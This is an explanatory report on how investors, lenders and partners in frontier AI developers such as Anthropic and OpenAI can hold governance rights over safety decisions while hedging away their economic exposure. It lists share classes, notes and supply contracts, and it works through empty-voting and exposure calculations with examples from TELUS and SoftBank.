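# Governance rights held by hedged or decoupled investors in frontier AI developers

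## How control of a company comes apart from the risk of owning it

Investors in a company usually get both a claim on its value and some power over what it does. A shareholder gets dividends and a vote, while a lender gets interest and can require the borrower to ask permission before taking certain actions. A governance right is any such power to decide, block or influence a company's decisions. Economic exposure is what the holder gains or loses when the company's value changes. Corporate law mostly treats the two as a package, but modern financial markets let an investor pass the exposure to someone else and keep the right. In *The New Vote Buying*, the legal scholars Hu and Black (2006) called this separation decoupling.

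Decoupling matters for frontier AI developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train some of the most capable AI systems. Investors, lenders and business partners hold governance rights over these companies, whose products might do serious harm. The usual argument for trusting these holders is that they will lose money if they use their rights badly, but a holder that has hedged may not.

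### What a share and a loan carry

A share gives its owner a financial interest in the company through dividends, a claim on part of whatever remains if the company winds up, and the gain or loss when the share price moves. It also gives the owner some control, through votes on directors and mergers, the right to inspect company records and the right to sue. The owner also benefits from the directors' fiduciary duties, their legal obligation to act for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves. Most listed companies give each share one vote, so voting power grows in proportion to the stake.

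A loan also gives the lender several kinds of rights. Hu and Black (2008), in *Debt, Equity, and Hybrid Decoupling*, list economic rights to interest and principal, contractual rights to enforce, waive or change the terms, and legal rights, such as taking part in bankruptcy proceedings. Much of the lender's power comes from covenants, which are promises the borrower makes in the loan agreement, such as to keep a minimum amount of cash. A borrower about to break a covenant needs the lender's cooperation, and the lender can charge for it.

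A company that needs cash may have to give up control to get it. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes how MPower Financing, a student-loan company, ran short of cash in early 2025 and risked breaching a minimum-cash covenant. Two of its existing lenders proposed new financing. A committee of independent directors looked for other offers, then accepted the lenders' proposal, which let them raise their combined holding of the common stock from about 25% to nearly 85%.

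### Why holders have the power at all

The argument for giving shareholders the vote starts from the fact that they are paid last. Workers, suppliers and lenders have contracts for fixed sums, and shareholders take what is left. Shareholders gain each extra dollar of value and lose each wasted one, so they have a reason to vote for whatever makes the company more valuable. As Hu and Black (2008) put it in *Equity and Debt Decoupling and Empty Voting II*, more shares mean a stronger incentive, so it makes sense for them to carry more votes.

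Tying votes to shares has other uses. Managers run other people's property, and their authority is legitimate largely because the owners vote. The tie also makes takeovers possible, since a buyer who thinks a company is badly run can buy enough shares to replace the people running it.

Judges in Delaware, the state whose law governs most large American companies, have adopted this reasoning. In *Kurz v. Holbrook*, a Delaware court reasoned that the vote is legitimate because "stockholders with economic ownership are expressing their collective view" on whether a course of action will increase stockholders' wealth (quoted in Hu and Hamermesh, 2024, *The Shareholder Franchise, Transformative Investor Changes, and Motivational Misalignments*). The state's Supreme Court later endorsed this language. The matching assumption about lenders is that they want a healthy borrower to stay out of bankruptcy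 and a failing one to keep as much of its value as possible.

This claim concerns only motive, which is just part of voting well. A small shareholder may be fully exposed and still not read the papers. The law also enforces the premise less strictly than the judges' language suggests, and voters' exposure is assumed far more often than it is checked. Hu and Hamermesh find that Delaware courts enforce the premise directly mainly when a company relies on a shareholder vote to show that a disputed deal was sound, or when someone transfers votes without the economic interest that goes with them. Otherwise the courts have generally let decoupled shareholders cast ordinary votes, including votes for directors.

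### How the risk leaves and the right stays

Five instruments do most of the work.

- A put option gives a shareholder the right to sell at a fixed price until a set date, so that any fall below that price lands on whoever sold the option.
- A collar combines a put with a call option that the shareholder sells, which lets the call's buyer take the shares at a higher fixed price and so caps the shareholder's gain as well as its loss.
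- A short sale is a sale of borrowed shares, which the seller must later buy back and return, so it makes money when the price falls and offsets losses on shares that the same investor owns.
- A total return swap passes the gains and losses on a share or loan to another party, usually in exchange for a regular payment, while the first party keeps the asset.
- A credit default swap pays its buyer if a named borrower defaults, so a lender that buys one has in effect insured its loan.

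Hu and Black give an example of a collar on shares trading at $50, with a floor at $45 and a cap at $60. Leaving aside the cost of the options, the holder can lose at most $5 a share and gain at most $10. None of the five instruments, by itself, takes away a shareholder's vote or alters a lender's loan agreement.

Older law against vote buying is hard to apply to hedging investors because it covers deals in which a seller hands over a vote and a buyer pays for it. Hu and Black point out that a hedging investor reaches the same position as a vote buyer through two ordinary trades, first buying shares with their votes and then shedding the risk, so no vote changes hands separately from a share.

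An investor can also vote without bearing the financial risk of ownership by borrowing shares and not selling them. Under a standard share loan, the borrower becomes the legal owner and can vote, while the lender keeps the gains and losses. An investor can therefore borrow shares just before the record date, when the company fixes the list of people entitled to vote, return them straight afterwards, and still vote.

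### Empty voters, hidden owners and empty creditors

Classifying holders requires knowing their net exposure, which is their economic exposure after counting hedges, insurance and related interests, such as shares in a company on the other side of a deal. Hu and Black call this total the "overall economic interest". It can be positive, zero or negative, and the governance right looks the same in each case.

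An empty voter is a shareholder whose voting power exceeds its net economic exposure, though Hu and Black use the term only when the gap is substantial. Hu (2015), in *Financial Innovation and Governance Mechanisms*, imagines a hedge fund that buys 1,000,000 shares and hedges until it has the economic equivalent of 200,000. The fund casts a million votes but loses only about $200,000 if the share price falls by one dollar. It still gains when the price rises, so it has a reason to vote for what raises the price, but a weaker one than an unhedged holder of the same shares. Hu is unsure whether empty voting does harm on balance. One argument in its favour is that shareholders often fail to organise against incompetent managers because each owns too little to make the effort worthwhile, and someone who can gather votes cheaply may succeed.

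If the same fund hedges further, until it gains from a fall in the share price as if it had sold short 300,000 shares, it keeps its million votes but is net short, meaning that its net exposure is negative. It now gains when the company does badly, and Hu treats this as the case where the doubt about harm disappears. Hu and Black give an example from 2006, when the Delaware company Multi-Fineline Electronix (M-Flex) bid for MFS Technologies of Singapore. M-Flex's charter required approval from a majority of its minority shareholders, and a committee of its board concluded that the deal was bad for them. The hedge fund Stark held at least 48% of the minority shares and had hedged most or all of the risk on them. It also owned a large stake in MFS, so it would profit as a seller if M-Flex overpaid. This account rests largely on M-Flex's court complaint, which Hu and Black take as correct, and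 the deal later collapsed for other reasons. But Stark's positions alone make its incentive plain, and much of that incentive came from its stake in a different company.

Hu and Black's definition of empty voting also covers much older arrangements, such as share classes with extra votes. A founder may hold most of the votes and a small part of the equity without hedging, under the company's charter, which all investors can see.

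Hidden ownership is the reverse pattern, in which an investor has economic exposure without disclosed votes but can often obtain the votes in practice. American rules require disclosure from anyone with voting power over more than 5% of a listed company. Suppose an investor wants the gains on 6% without disclosing its position. It signs a swap with a bank, which agrees to pay it the return on those shares in cash. The bank usually buys the shares to cover its own position. If the investor later wants to vote, it can cancel the swap and buy the bank's shares, or ask the bank to vote them as the investor wishes, which sometimes happens in Britain. Until then the bank is an empty voter, with 6% of the votes and no stake in the result. In May 2007 the hedge funds SAC Capital Advisors and Jana Partners claimed to be the largest economic owners of the broker TD Ameritrade, with 8.4% between them,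 and Hu and Black report that the funds had made no public filing. In 2008 a New York federal court ruled against two other funds that had used the method, but the appeal court left the central question open.

A lender can also keep its control rights while insuring itself against the borrower's default, which makes it an "empty creditor." Hu gives the example of a bank that lends a company $10 million and buys $50 million of credit default swaps on it. If the company failed and its debt became worthless, the bank would lose $10 million and collect $50 million. A normal lender will often waive a broken covenant or extend the repayment schedule because a borrower that survives is worth more to it than a bankrupt one, but this bank has a reason to refuse. Even a lender whose hedge exactly offsets its loan has little reason, apart from its reputation, to spend time on a rescue. The seller of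 the swaps would pay for the failure, but it is normally not part of the negotiations.

These hedges are useful because a bank is more willing to make a loan it can insure, and Hu and Black do not claim that debt decoupling does more harm than good. They also show that investors can hedge one type of asset with a contract on another. A lender can protect itself with put options on the borrower's shares, and a shareholder can use credit default swaps on the company's debt. Someone who checks shareholders only for share hedges and lenders only for loan hedges will therefore miss some hedges.

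Hu and Black had collected 21 cases of these strategies in 2006 and more than 80 by 2008, from over 20 countries. The cases show that the strategies work in practice, but they are not enough to estimate how common the strategies are, particularly when many of the positions are secret. Hu and Hamermesh argue that the pattern has since spread from hedge funds to ordinary asset managers, who do this unintentionally because they hold shares in so many companies and so many derivatives at once.

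### Safety decisions, and the harm that owners never bore

A safety decision is a choice to pause, delay, restrict or release an AI system, or to spend money on safeguards, that takes into account the harm the system might do. Examples include stopping a training run when a model behaves dangerously, or releasing the model anyway after weighing the danger. Executives and directors make most of these decisions, and holders of governance rights influence them indirectly by choosing the directors, refusing consent or withholding money.

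Requiring everyone with power over a developer to carry the full risk of owning it would deal with the net short shareholder, but it would not make the developer's decisions safe. Full exposure only gives owners a reason to vote for what serves the value of their shares. They feel harm to strangers only when it returns to the company as damages, fines or lost customers. Other people bear the rest, and a shareholder can ordinarily lose no more than its investment, however large the disaster. A hedge can also influence an owner towards either more or less caution, because it may reduce the owner's losses from a delay as well as from an accident.

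Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek to maximise its long-term value for the stockholders and, as Greco and Guarnera explain, may consider everyone else only as a means to that end. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a different form, the public benefit corporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require directors of these companies to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter.

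Some of MPower's stockholders sued over its financing, and in July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed their claims in the first written decision on what this means when control of such a company changes hands. The court held that the directors had no duty to seek the highest value for stockholders to the exclusion of the other interests. The statute protects directors who balance the interests in an informed and disinterested way, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the result. A board would have a good deal of legal room to pause a training run at its stockholders' expense.

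Outsiders cannot make the company pause. The directors do not owe their balancing duty to the people the company might harm, and only stockholders can sue to enforce it. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. As the statute is worded, this threshold depends on share ownership, so a stockholder who had hedged away all financial exposure could still meet it.

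## Listing the rights that investors, lenders and partners hold

The first step in judging a holder is to list its rights. Each entry needs to name the holder, the right, the decision it affects and the document that creates it. The document determines who can change the right and whether outsiders can read its terms. A Delaware company's charter binds every shareholder and is a public record even when the company is private. An agreement with a single investor binds only its signatories, who may never publish it.

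The list is more useful if it also notes what kind of power each right gives. Some rights let the holder decide a matter, for example by electing a director, while others let it block one, as when a borrower needs its lender's consent to take on more debt. Access to information gives no control by itself, but it can help the holder judge when to use its other rights or when to hedge. For example, a board observer, who attends meetings without voting, may learn early that the company has paused a training run. Companies often describe a partner as having no voting rights, but that description doesn't show whether the partner can withhold money or chips.

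### Shares in Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to publish a prospectus before it listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. The first public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, and the final prospectus came two days later, after the company had priced its shares at $83. The share counts changed between versions, so an inventory should use those in the final prospectus.

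Two classes of Anthropic shares carry a claim on the company's value. Class A shares have one vote each. Class N shares have the same economic rights but no votes, except where the law requires a vote, and Anthropic describes their holders as "primarily strategic business partners". Class N shares generally convert into Class A when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated third party, so the buyer gets votes that the seller didn't have. Three other classes have votes but no economic rights. They belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board; the Founder LLC, which has 50.1% of the vote on general matters; and employees.

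That leaves all Class A holders together with 49.9% of the general vote, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, and in board elections they vote only on the minority of seats that the trust does not fill. Outside investors have less than that, because the seven co-founders personally hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some options. Outside votes could still decide a matter if the founders disagree. According to National Law Review's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7*, the Founder LLC's share is then voted in proportion to everyone else's. In such a deadlock, the vote of any outside shareholder, including an empty voter, would count for about twice as much as usual.

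Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest outside shareholders. *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), used the final prospectus to put Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the company and Google's at 13.4%. Both stakes are in Class N. Shortly before the IPO pricing, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* put Amazon's share of that class at 33.9% and Google's at 31.6%. These percentages imply about 5.7 billion Class N shares, more than two-fifths of all outstanding shares.

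The exception for votes required by law lets Amazon and Google together block any charter amendment that would change the special rights of Class N shares for the worse. Delaware law gives a class a separate vote on such amendments even if the charter gives it no votes, and the two companies hold about two-thirds of Class N. This is the one real blocking power the exception gives them, and it does not extend to how Anthropic trains or releases models.

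Conversion on sale matters more in the long run. If Google sold its whole stake to unaffiliated buyers, they would hold roughly a tenth of the general vote, and the other Class A holders' share would shrink. Amazon cannot sell its whole stake quickly. Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares* reports that Amazon's lock-up, an agreement not to sell after the listing, releases only 1.8% of its holding after 27 days and lasts up to 365 days. Once its shares are released, Amazon could in principle sell them to a bank and take back the gains and losses through a total return swap. That would make the bank an empty voter, unless the charter's definition of an unaffiliated buyer rules this out.

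Seven suppliers also bought $26 billion of stock at the offer price in a private sale alongside the listing. Google and the chip designer Nvidia bought $10 billion each, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought the rest. The shares bought by the six suppliers other than Google would together carry under 1.5% of the general vote even if all were Class A.

All seven suppliers have the right to sue over the directors' balancing duties without a vote, because each bought far more than the required $2 million of shares (about 24,000 at $83).

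### Amazon's convertible notes, and seats on the board

Amazon and Google built much of their stakes in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares at a set price. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives conversion prices of about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. Some of Amazon's notes had become preferred stock before the listing (Fortune, 2026). By November, Amazon held all the convertible notes still outstanding, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

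Those notes had a face value of $6.2 billion and a claim on 1.84 billion Class N shares. About 293 million of the shares were issued at the listing. The rest of the claim is in the form of what the prospectus calls rollover notes, which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under a 12% cap on Amazon's ownership. Anthropic must repay any unconverted notes in cash when they fall due. Amazon would hold 23.6% of the company without the cap, which it can waive but has chosen not to. The cap must use a different base from the ordinary ownership percentage, since Amazon already has 14.6% of the shares outstanding. Google has a similar cap of 14.99%.

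This inventory lists the notes as a right to acquire more non-voting shares and, until they convert, as a loan. Amazon's position resembles hidden ownership because its economic exposure far exceeds its votes. But Anthropic has disclosed the position, and Amazon cannot turn it into votes of its own under the published conversion terms.

Amazon also has neither a board seat nor an observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Google had neither in early 2025, according to court disclosures from that time summarised by Allocations, a company that serves private investment funds. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, joined the board when Spark led a funding round in 2023, according to Business Standard's *Who are the key investors backing AI startup Anthropic ahead of IPO?* A director takes part in whatever comes before the board, including a decision to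 delay a model, but she owes her duties to the company, not to the firm she came from. Spark could not keep such a seat with its own votes, because the Founder LLC outvotes everyone else on the directors the trust does not choose.

### Funding conditions and supply contracts

Anthropic's financing and supply contracts give its partners more practical influence than their shares do. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with the prospectus and found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google has since paid in $10 billion through the private share sale. A delayed release would normally reduce revenue, and if revenue fell below a target, Anthropic could lose access to some of the remaining money even if Google did not object to the delay or know the reason for it.

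Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each released when Anthropic meets a computing capacity milestone. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036 and pay any shortfall. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Pausing training would therefore not save Anthropic money under this contract, and it would be paying for idle machines unless it found another use for them.

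Broadcom is a supplier, lender and shareholder of Anthropic. It leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary for about $125.2 billion over five years, and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of part of the rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. They give Anthropic more time to pay for its chips but no cash, and the higher rate gives it a reason to avoid a breach.

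These terms matter because the sums are large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against about $131 billion in hand. With that gap, Anthropic will need its suppliers' goodwill for years. The MPower case shows how far a lender can extend its control when a borrower runs short of cash, but Anthropic is far from that point, since its operations made a profit in the second quarter of 2026.

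The exhibits also contain a clear case of decoupling among insiders. Two charities that own Anthropic shares have given the chief executive, Dario Amodei, irrevocable proxies, which permanently let him vote those shares while the charities keep the gains and losses.

### What Anthropic has not published

Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, as securities rules allow for information that is not material and that the company treats as confidential. Rijo lists among the missing items the revenue targets behind Google's funding, the capacity units behind Amazon's, the price of each group of chips and several conversion prices. Outsiders can see that the money depends on conditions but cannot work out how long a pause would have to last to breach one. The same list includes financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, a chip lease and a credit agreement, but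 no cloud-service contract. The public relies on Anthropic's own summary in the prospectus for the terms of the $110 billion Amazon commitment.

The list of holders has gaps too. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* notes that the list does not name investors who hold less than 5% and sold no shares in the offering, which leaves out several large venture funds. Cape Fear Advisors found that the sections on principal holders and related parties in the 10 November version covered only holders of voting securities. Amazon and Google own non-voting stock, so those sections left out the largest business relationships. Anyone building an inventory also has to read the descriptions of contracts and risks and check the partners' own filings.

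### OpenAI

OpenAI is still private and has no public prospectus. To learn what rights its investors hold, outsiders have to rely on company announcements, on what the investors tell their own shareholders, and on the terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained before OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The restructuring turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI Group's directors, so investors do not elect them.

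Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring, a share that later funding rounds have diluted. It had a non-voting observer seat on the earlier board from late 2023 until it gave up the seat in July 2024. Its strongest demonstrated power was its ability to block the restructuring, which required its agreement. The two companies took until October 2025 to settle terms for a plan that OpenAI had announced in May. Whether Microsoft still has consent rights over matters such as a merger depends on agreements that neither company has published.

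Both companies published a summary of the October 2025 terms. Microsoft kept rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI broadly means AI that matches people at most valuable work, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached it. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

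The companies revised these terms in April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider, though they normally appear first on Microsoft's. The revenue payments now run until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how the technology progresses. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI stood to save money, and Microsoft to lose it, if a panel decided that a system had reached AGI. The new payment terms removed that financial stake in a judgement that bears on safety.

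OpenAI's other large partners invested on conditions, as Anthropic's did. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, of which $35 billion depends on conditions that the companies have not published in full. Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank each agreed to invest $30 billion, bringing SoftBank's stake to roughly 13%. None of the three announced a board seat as part of the deal. SoftBank had earlier used a funding condition to press for a change in who controlled OpenAI and on what terms, without needing a vote. Under its 2025 agreement, a planned $40 billion investment could have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

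### SpaceX

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and listed its own shares later that year. Investors in xAI received SpaceX shares, so they now vote in a company where AI is one of several businesses. Their votes have little effect because Musk controls the company through shares that carry ten votes each.

The list of parties with rights over Anthropic should also include SpaceX. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a contract under which SpaceX supplies Anthropic with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can cancel the contract, so SpaceX, a competitor, can withdraw part of the capacity that Anthropic uses to train and run its models.

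### Which rights reach a safety decision

The table lists the main rights. A right is "direct" if its holder takes part in the decision to pause, restrict or release a system, and "indirect" if its holder can influence who decides or what the decision costs.

| Holder | Right | Decision affected | Source of the right | Reach to safety decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Class A holders | One vote a share, 49.9% of the general vote together | Election of a minority of directors, general stockholder matters | Charter | Indirect |
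| Amazon and Google at Anthropic | Class N shares, with a vote only where the law requires it | Changes to the terms of Class N | Charter and Delaware law | None through the shares |
| Amazon at Anthropic | Conversion of notes, and waiver of its 12% cap | Size of its own stake | Note agreements, partly redacted | None through conversion |
| Spark Capital at Anthropic | Board representation gained in 2023 | Matters before the board | Terms of the 2023 investment | Direct, through one director |
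| Dario Amodei | Votes of two charities' shares | General stockholder matters | Irrevocable proxies | Indirect, beyond his own role as an executive |
| Google at Anthropic | Funding tied to revenue | Cash available | Financing agreement, targets redacted | Indirect |
| Amazon at Anthropic | Funding tied to capacity, and minimum cloud payments | Cash and cost of computing | Financing agreement and cloud contract | Indirect |
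| Broadcom at Anthropic | Chip lease, and a higher interest rate after a breach | Cost of chips | Lease and note agreement | Indirect |
| SpaceX at Anthropic | Cancellation of a cloud contract | Computing capacity | Supply contract | Indirect |
| Microsoft at OpenAI | Licence to models and products until 2032 | Where OpenAI's models are in use | Partnership agreement, published in summary | Possibly direct |
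| Amazon at OpenAI | $35 billion of funding subject to conditions | Cash available | Investment agreement, unpublished | Indirect |
| SoftBank and Nvidia at OpenAI | Shares, with no announced board seat | Not known | Investment agreements, unpublished | Not known |
| SpaceX's outside shareholders | One vote a share, against ten for Musk's | Directors and general matters | Charter | Indirect and weak |

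Microsoft's licence is the hardest entry to classify. If OpenAI withdrew a model as too dangerous, Microsoft might still have a right to offer it in its own products, and the October 2025 summary refers only to "appropriate safety guardrails" for models built after AGI. In 2023 the two companies also ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose approval either company needed before releasing the most capable models. This gave a business partner direct power over a safety decision. The published summaries of the 2025 and 2026 terms do not mention the board, so it is unclear whether it still exists.

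No published term lets an outside investor or partner order or forbid a particular release at Anthropic, though a redacted term might. Investors and partners influence the company mostly through money and computing capacity. Counting only shareholders' votes would give Amazon and Google almost no weight, even though a missed target could cost Anthropic billions of dollars in funding while it had a model paused.

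## Calculating what a holder stands to gain or lose

After listing the rights, the next step is to work out how much each holder would gain or lose if the company's value changed. The calculation has three parts:

net exposure = shares held − share-equivalent of hedges ± related interests

The share-equivalent of a hedge is the number of shares whose gains and losses it cancels. A related interest, such as a stake in a competitor, counts as the number of the company's shares that would produce the same gain or loss. Hu and Black call the subtotal of the first two parts, before related interests are added, "net economic ownership" and distinguish it from the full total. The subtotal is useful because hedges are contracts with definite terms, whereas the effect of a related interest is usually an estimate.

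Suppose a developer with one vote per share is worth $1,000 billion, and an investor holds 4% of it, worth $40 billion. Every $1 billion fall in the developer's value costs the investor $40 million. The investor then signs a total return swap with a bank on $30 billion of the shares, paying the bank any gain on them and collecting any loss. If the developer's value falls by 10%, the investor loses $4 billion on the shares and collects $3 billion from the bank. The net loss of $1 billion is the same as it would be on an unhedged 1% stake, but the investor still has 4% of the votes.

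If the swap covers $50 billion of shares, which is more than the investor owns, the investor's net exposure is minus 1%. It gains $10 million for every $1 billion the developer loses in value, and it keeps the same number of votes.

Related interests can change the answer just as much. Suppose the investor with the $30 billion swap also owns a stake in a rival that gains $15 million for every $1 billion the first developer loses. That stake counts as minus 1.5%, which takes the investor's net exposure from 1% to minus 0.5%. Nobody can know the $15 million figure with much confidence, so it is better to find the point where the conclusion changes. Here, any figure above $10 million makes the investor net short.

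A holder's share of the votes needs a separate calculation when a company has several classes of stock. Based on the holdings published around Anthropic's listing, Class A makes up about 57% of the shares that have a claim on the company's value and carries 49.9% of the general vote. A 4% stake in Anthropic therefore carries about 3.5% of the general vote if it is all in Class A, and normally none if it is all in Class N.

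### Options and delta

A swap offsets a holder's exposure to a fixed number of shares, but the number of shares an option offsets keeps changing. That number depends on the option's delta, which is the change in the option's value for each $1 change in the share price. A put option with a delta of minus 0.3 gains about 30 cents when the share price falls by $1, so it offsets three-tenths of a share. If the share price drops far below the put's strike price, the delta approaches minus 1 and the put offsets nearly a whole share.

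Hu and Black's collar, with limits of $45 and $60 on a $50 share, has a floor at 90% of the current price and a cap at 120%. The usual way to calculate its delta is the Black-Scholes formula, which needs an assumption about the share price's volatility. If volatility is 40% a year, the options expire in one year, and interest and dividends are ignored, the put has a delta of minus 0.32. The call the holder has sold subtracts another 0.40, so each share in the collar counts as 0.28 of a share.

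A month before expiry, with the share still at $50, the same calculation gives 0.77. The price now has little time to reach either option's strike, so the holder again bears most of any small price movement. If the investor had put its whole $40 billion stake in this collar, its exposure would have risen from about 1.1% of the developer to about 3.1% without any trade. Exposure therefore depends on the date used in the calculation, which for a shareholder vote should be the date of the vote.

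### Exposure in the outcome that the decision affects

Delta measures a holder's exposure to small price changes, but a serious AI incident could cause a very large one. Ranking holders by delta can give the opposite order from ranking them by what they would gain or lose in a large price change. The table shows the investor's gain or loss on the $40 billion stake when the options or swaps end, excluding fees and the cost of the options. The investor has 4% of the votes in every row.

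| Position | Developer loses 70% | Developer loses 10% | Developer gains 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares with no hedge | −$28 billion | −$4 billion | +$20 billion |
| Shares and a swap on $30 billion | −$7 billion | −$1 billion | +$5 billion |
| Shares and a swap on $50 billion | +$7 billion | +$1 billion | −$5 billion |
| Shares and a collar at 90% and 120% | −$4 billion | −$4 billion | +$8 billion |

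Measured by delta, the investor with the collar has about three times the exposure of the investor with the $30 billion swap with a month left. But if the developer loses 70% of its value, the collar limits the loss to $4 billion, while the investor with the swap loses $7 billion. Someone who relied only on delta, which measures exposure at today's price, would wrongly expect the investor with the collar to care more about a disaster.

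Exposure should therefore be calculated for the outcome that the decision affects. For a safety decision, exposure is the difference between the value of everything the holder owns if the incident happens and its value if the incident doesn't happen. Multiplying this difference by the probability of the incident gives a rough measure of the holder's financial reason to prevent it. An unhedged investor who faces a 1% chance of the 70% fall has an expected loss of $280 million. With the collar, the expected loss is $40 million, so the investor has a seventh of the financial reason to support a precaution.

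The calculation also needs a date, because a collar that expires next month gives no protection against an accident next year unless the holder renews it. But an investor who plans to sell next month has little financial reason to worry about next year, even without a hedge.

Related interests also need a separate estimate for each outcome. A minor failure at one developer might send its customers to a rival, so a stake in the rival would act as a hedge. An incident bad enough to bring a government ban on large training runs would probably hurt both companies, and the same stake would then add to the loss. Hedges can also fail in a crisis if the bank on the other side can't pay.

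Lawyers have already disputed whether a holder's exposure depends on the question being decided. In 2012 the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS proposed to merge its voting and non-voting shares into a single voting class. As Hu recounts, the hedge fund Mason Capital opposed the plan. It owned almost 32.8 million voting shares, or 18.73% of the total, and had sold short about 14.7 million voting and 18 million non-voting shares. Subtracting the shares it had sold short from those it owned left a net 61,900 shares, about 0.021% of the company.

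Subtraction treats the two classes as interchangeable, but Mason's profit depended on the price difference between them. A general stock market crash would have left Mason largely unharmed, while every ordinary TELUS shareholder would have lost money. If the plan had failed, both classes would probably have fallen in price, but Mason would still have gained if the non-voting shares fell further.

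Hu gave evidence for TELUS that Mason was therefore an empty voter with negative exposure. Black, his co-author on the original research, disagreed in a statement for Mason. He argued that a holder can be an empty voter on one issue but not on another, and that Mason had a real economic interest in a vote about the value of voting rights. The judge found Hu more persuasive and approved the plan.

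Black's general point is sound, since a holder may be almost indifferent to one decision and strongly affected by another, but it does little to help Mason's case. A financial stake in a vote is no reassurance if the holder gains when the other shareholders lose, so the calculation has to record the direction of the interest as well as its size. The simple subtraction is good enough for most safety decisions, because a serious incident would reduce the value of all classes of a developer's shares in much the same way.

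### Prepaid forward sales, and SoftBank's Alibaba shares

In a prepaid forward sale, a buyer, usually a bank, pays now for shares that the seller will deliver later. The seller often keeps the shares in the meantime. A seller that must deliver a fixed number of shares has no remaining exposure to them, because the buyer will receive whatever they are worth. In a variable contract, the number of shares depends on the price at the end, which can leave the seller with some of the gain or loss. An investor who sold three-quarters of the $40 billion stake through a fixed contract would be in the same position as with the $30 billion swap, except that it would already have the cash.

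SoftBank, now one of OpenAI's largest outside shareholders, used prepaid forward contracts for years on its shares in Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. It pledged 86 million shares under a variable contract in 2016 and got 13 million back at the end, according to SoftBank's *Settlement of Sale of Alibaba Shares by Variable Prepaid Forward Contract* (2019). It raised another $11.5 billion in April and May 2020. BNN Bloomberg (2020) listed $1.5 billion from a plain forward contract, $1.5 billion from a contract with a floor and $8.5 billion from a collar. A plain forward normally removes all the holder's exposure to the share price, while a floor or a collar leaves some of it. Calculating a holder's exposure therefore requires knowing which type of prepaid forward it signed.

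By August 2022 SoftBank had sold more than half of its Alibaba stake in this way, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg News' *SoftBank Raises $22 Billion by Selling Alibaba Derivatives*. That month it decided to deliver many of the shares early, which it expected to reduce its holding from 23.7% of Alibaba to 14.6% (SoftBank, *Physical Settlement of Alibaba Prepaid Forward Contracts, and Transfer of Alibaba Shares*, 2022). SoftBank had therefore kept about 9% of Alibaba's shares in its reported holding after the banks had paid for them.

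SoftBank did not expect the delivery to cause any new selling, because the banks had hedged their side in the market when they signed the contracts. The sale had its financial effect at signing, well before the shares were delivered.

SoftBank probably kept the votes until delivery as well. SoftBank's *Earnings Results for Q2 FY2022* (2022) dated the fall in its "voting ownership" below 20% to the early settlement, which would make little sense if SoftBank had given up the votes when it signed the contracts. This is an inference from the timing, since the August announcement did not state who voted the shares under contract. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2022 Annual Report* (2022) put SoftBank's holding at 23.9% in July 2022, but this is weaker evidence because the report counted as an owner anyone with the votes, the power to sell or the economic benefit.

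SoftBank also had the right to nominate one Alibaba director under a voting agreement that applied while it and certain affiliates owned at least 15% of the company. The right did not depend on SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, who left Alibaba's board in June 2020. The early delivery took SoftBank below the 15% threshold. In a filing reproduced in Alibaba's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2024), SoftBank confirmed that the provisions on nominating and voting for directors had lapsed for this reason.

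The threshold was based on shares owned, so SoftBank could sell much of the risk and keep its right to a board nominee until it handed over the shares. It could also have settled in cash and kept the shares. A similar threshold in an AI developer's investment agreement would have the same weakness.

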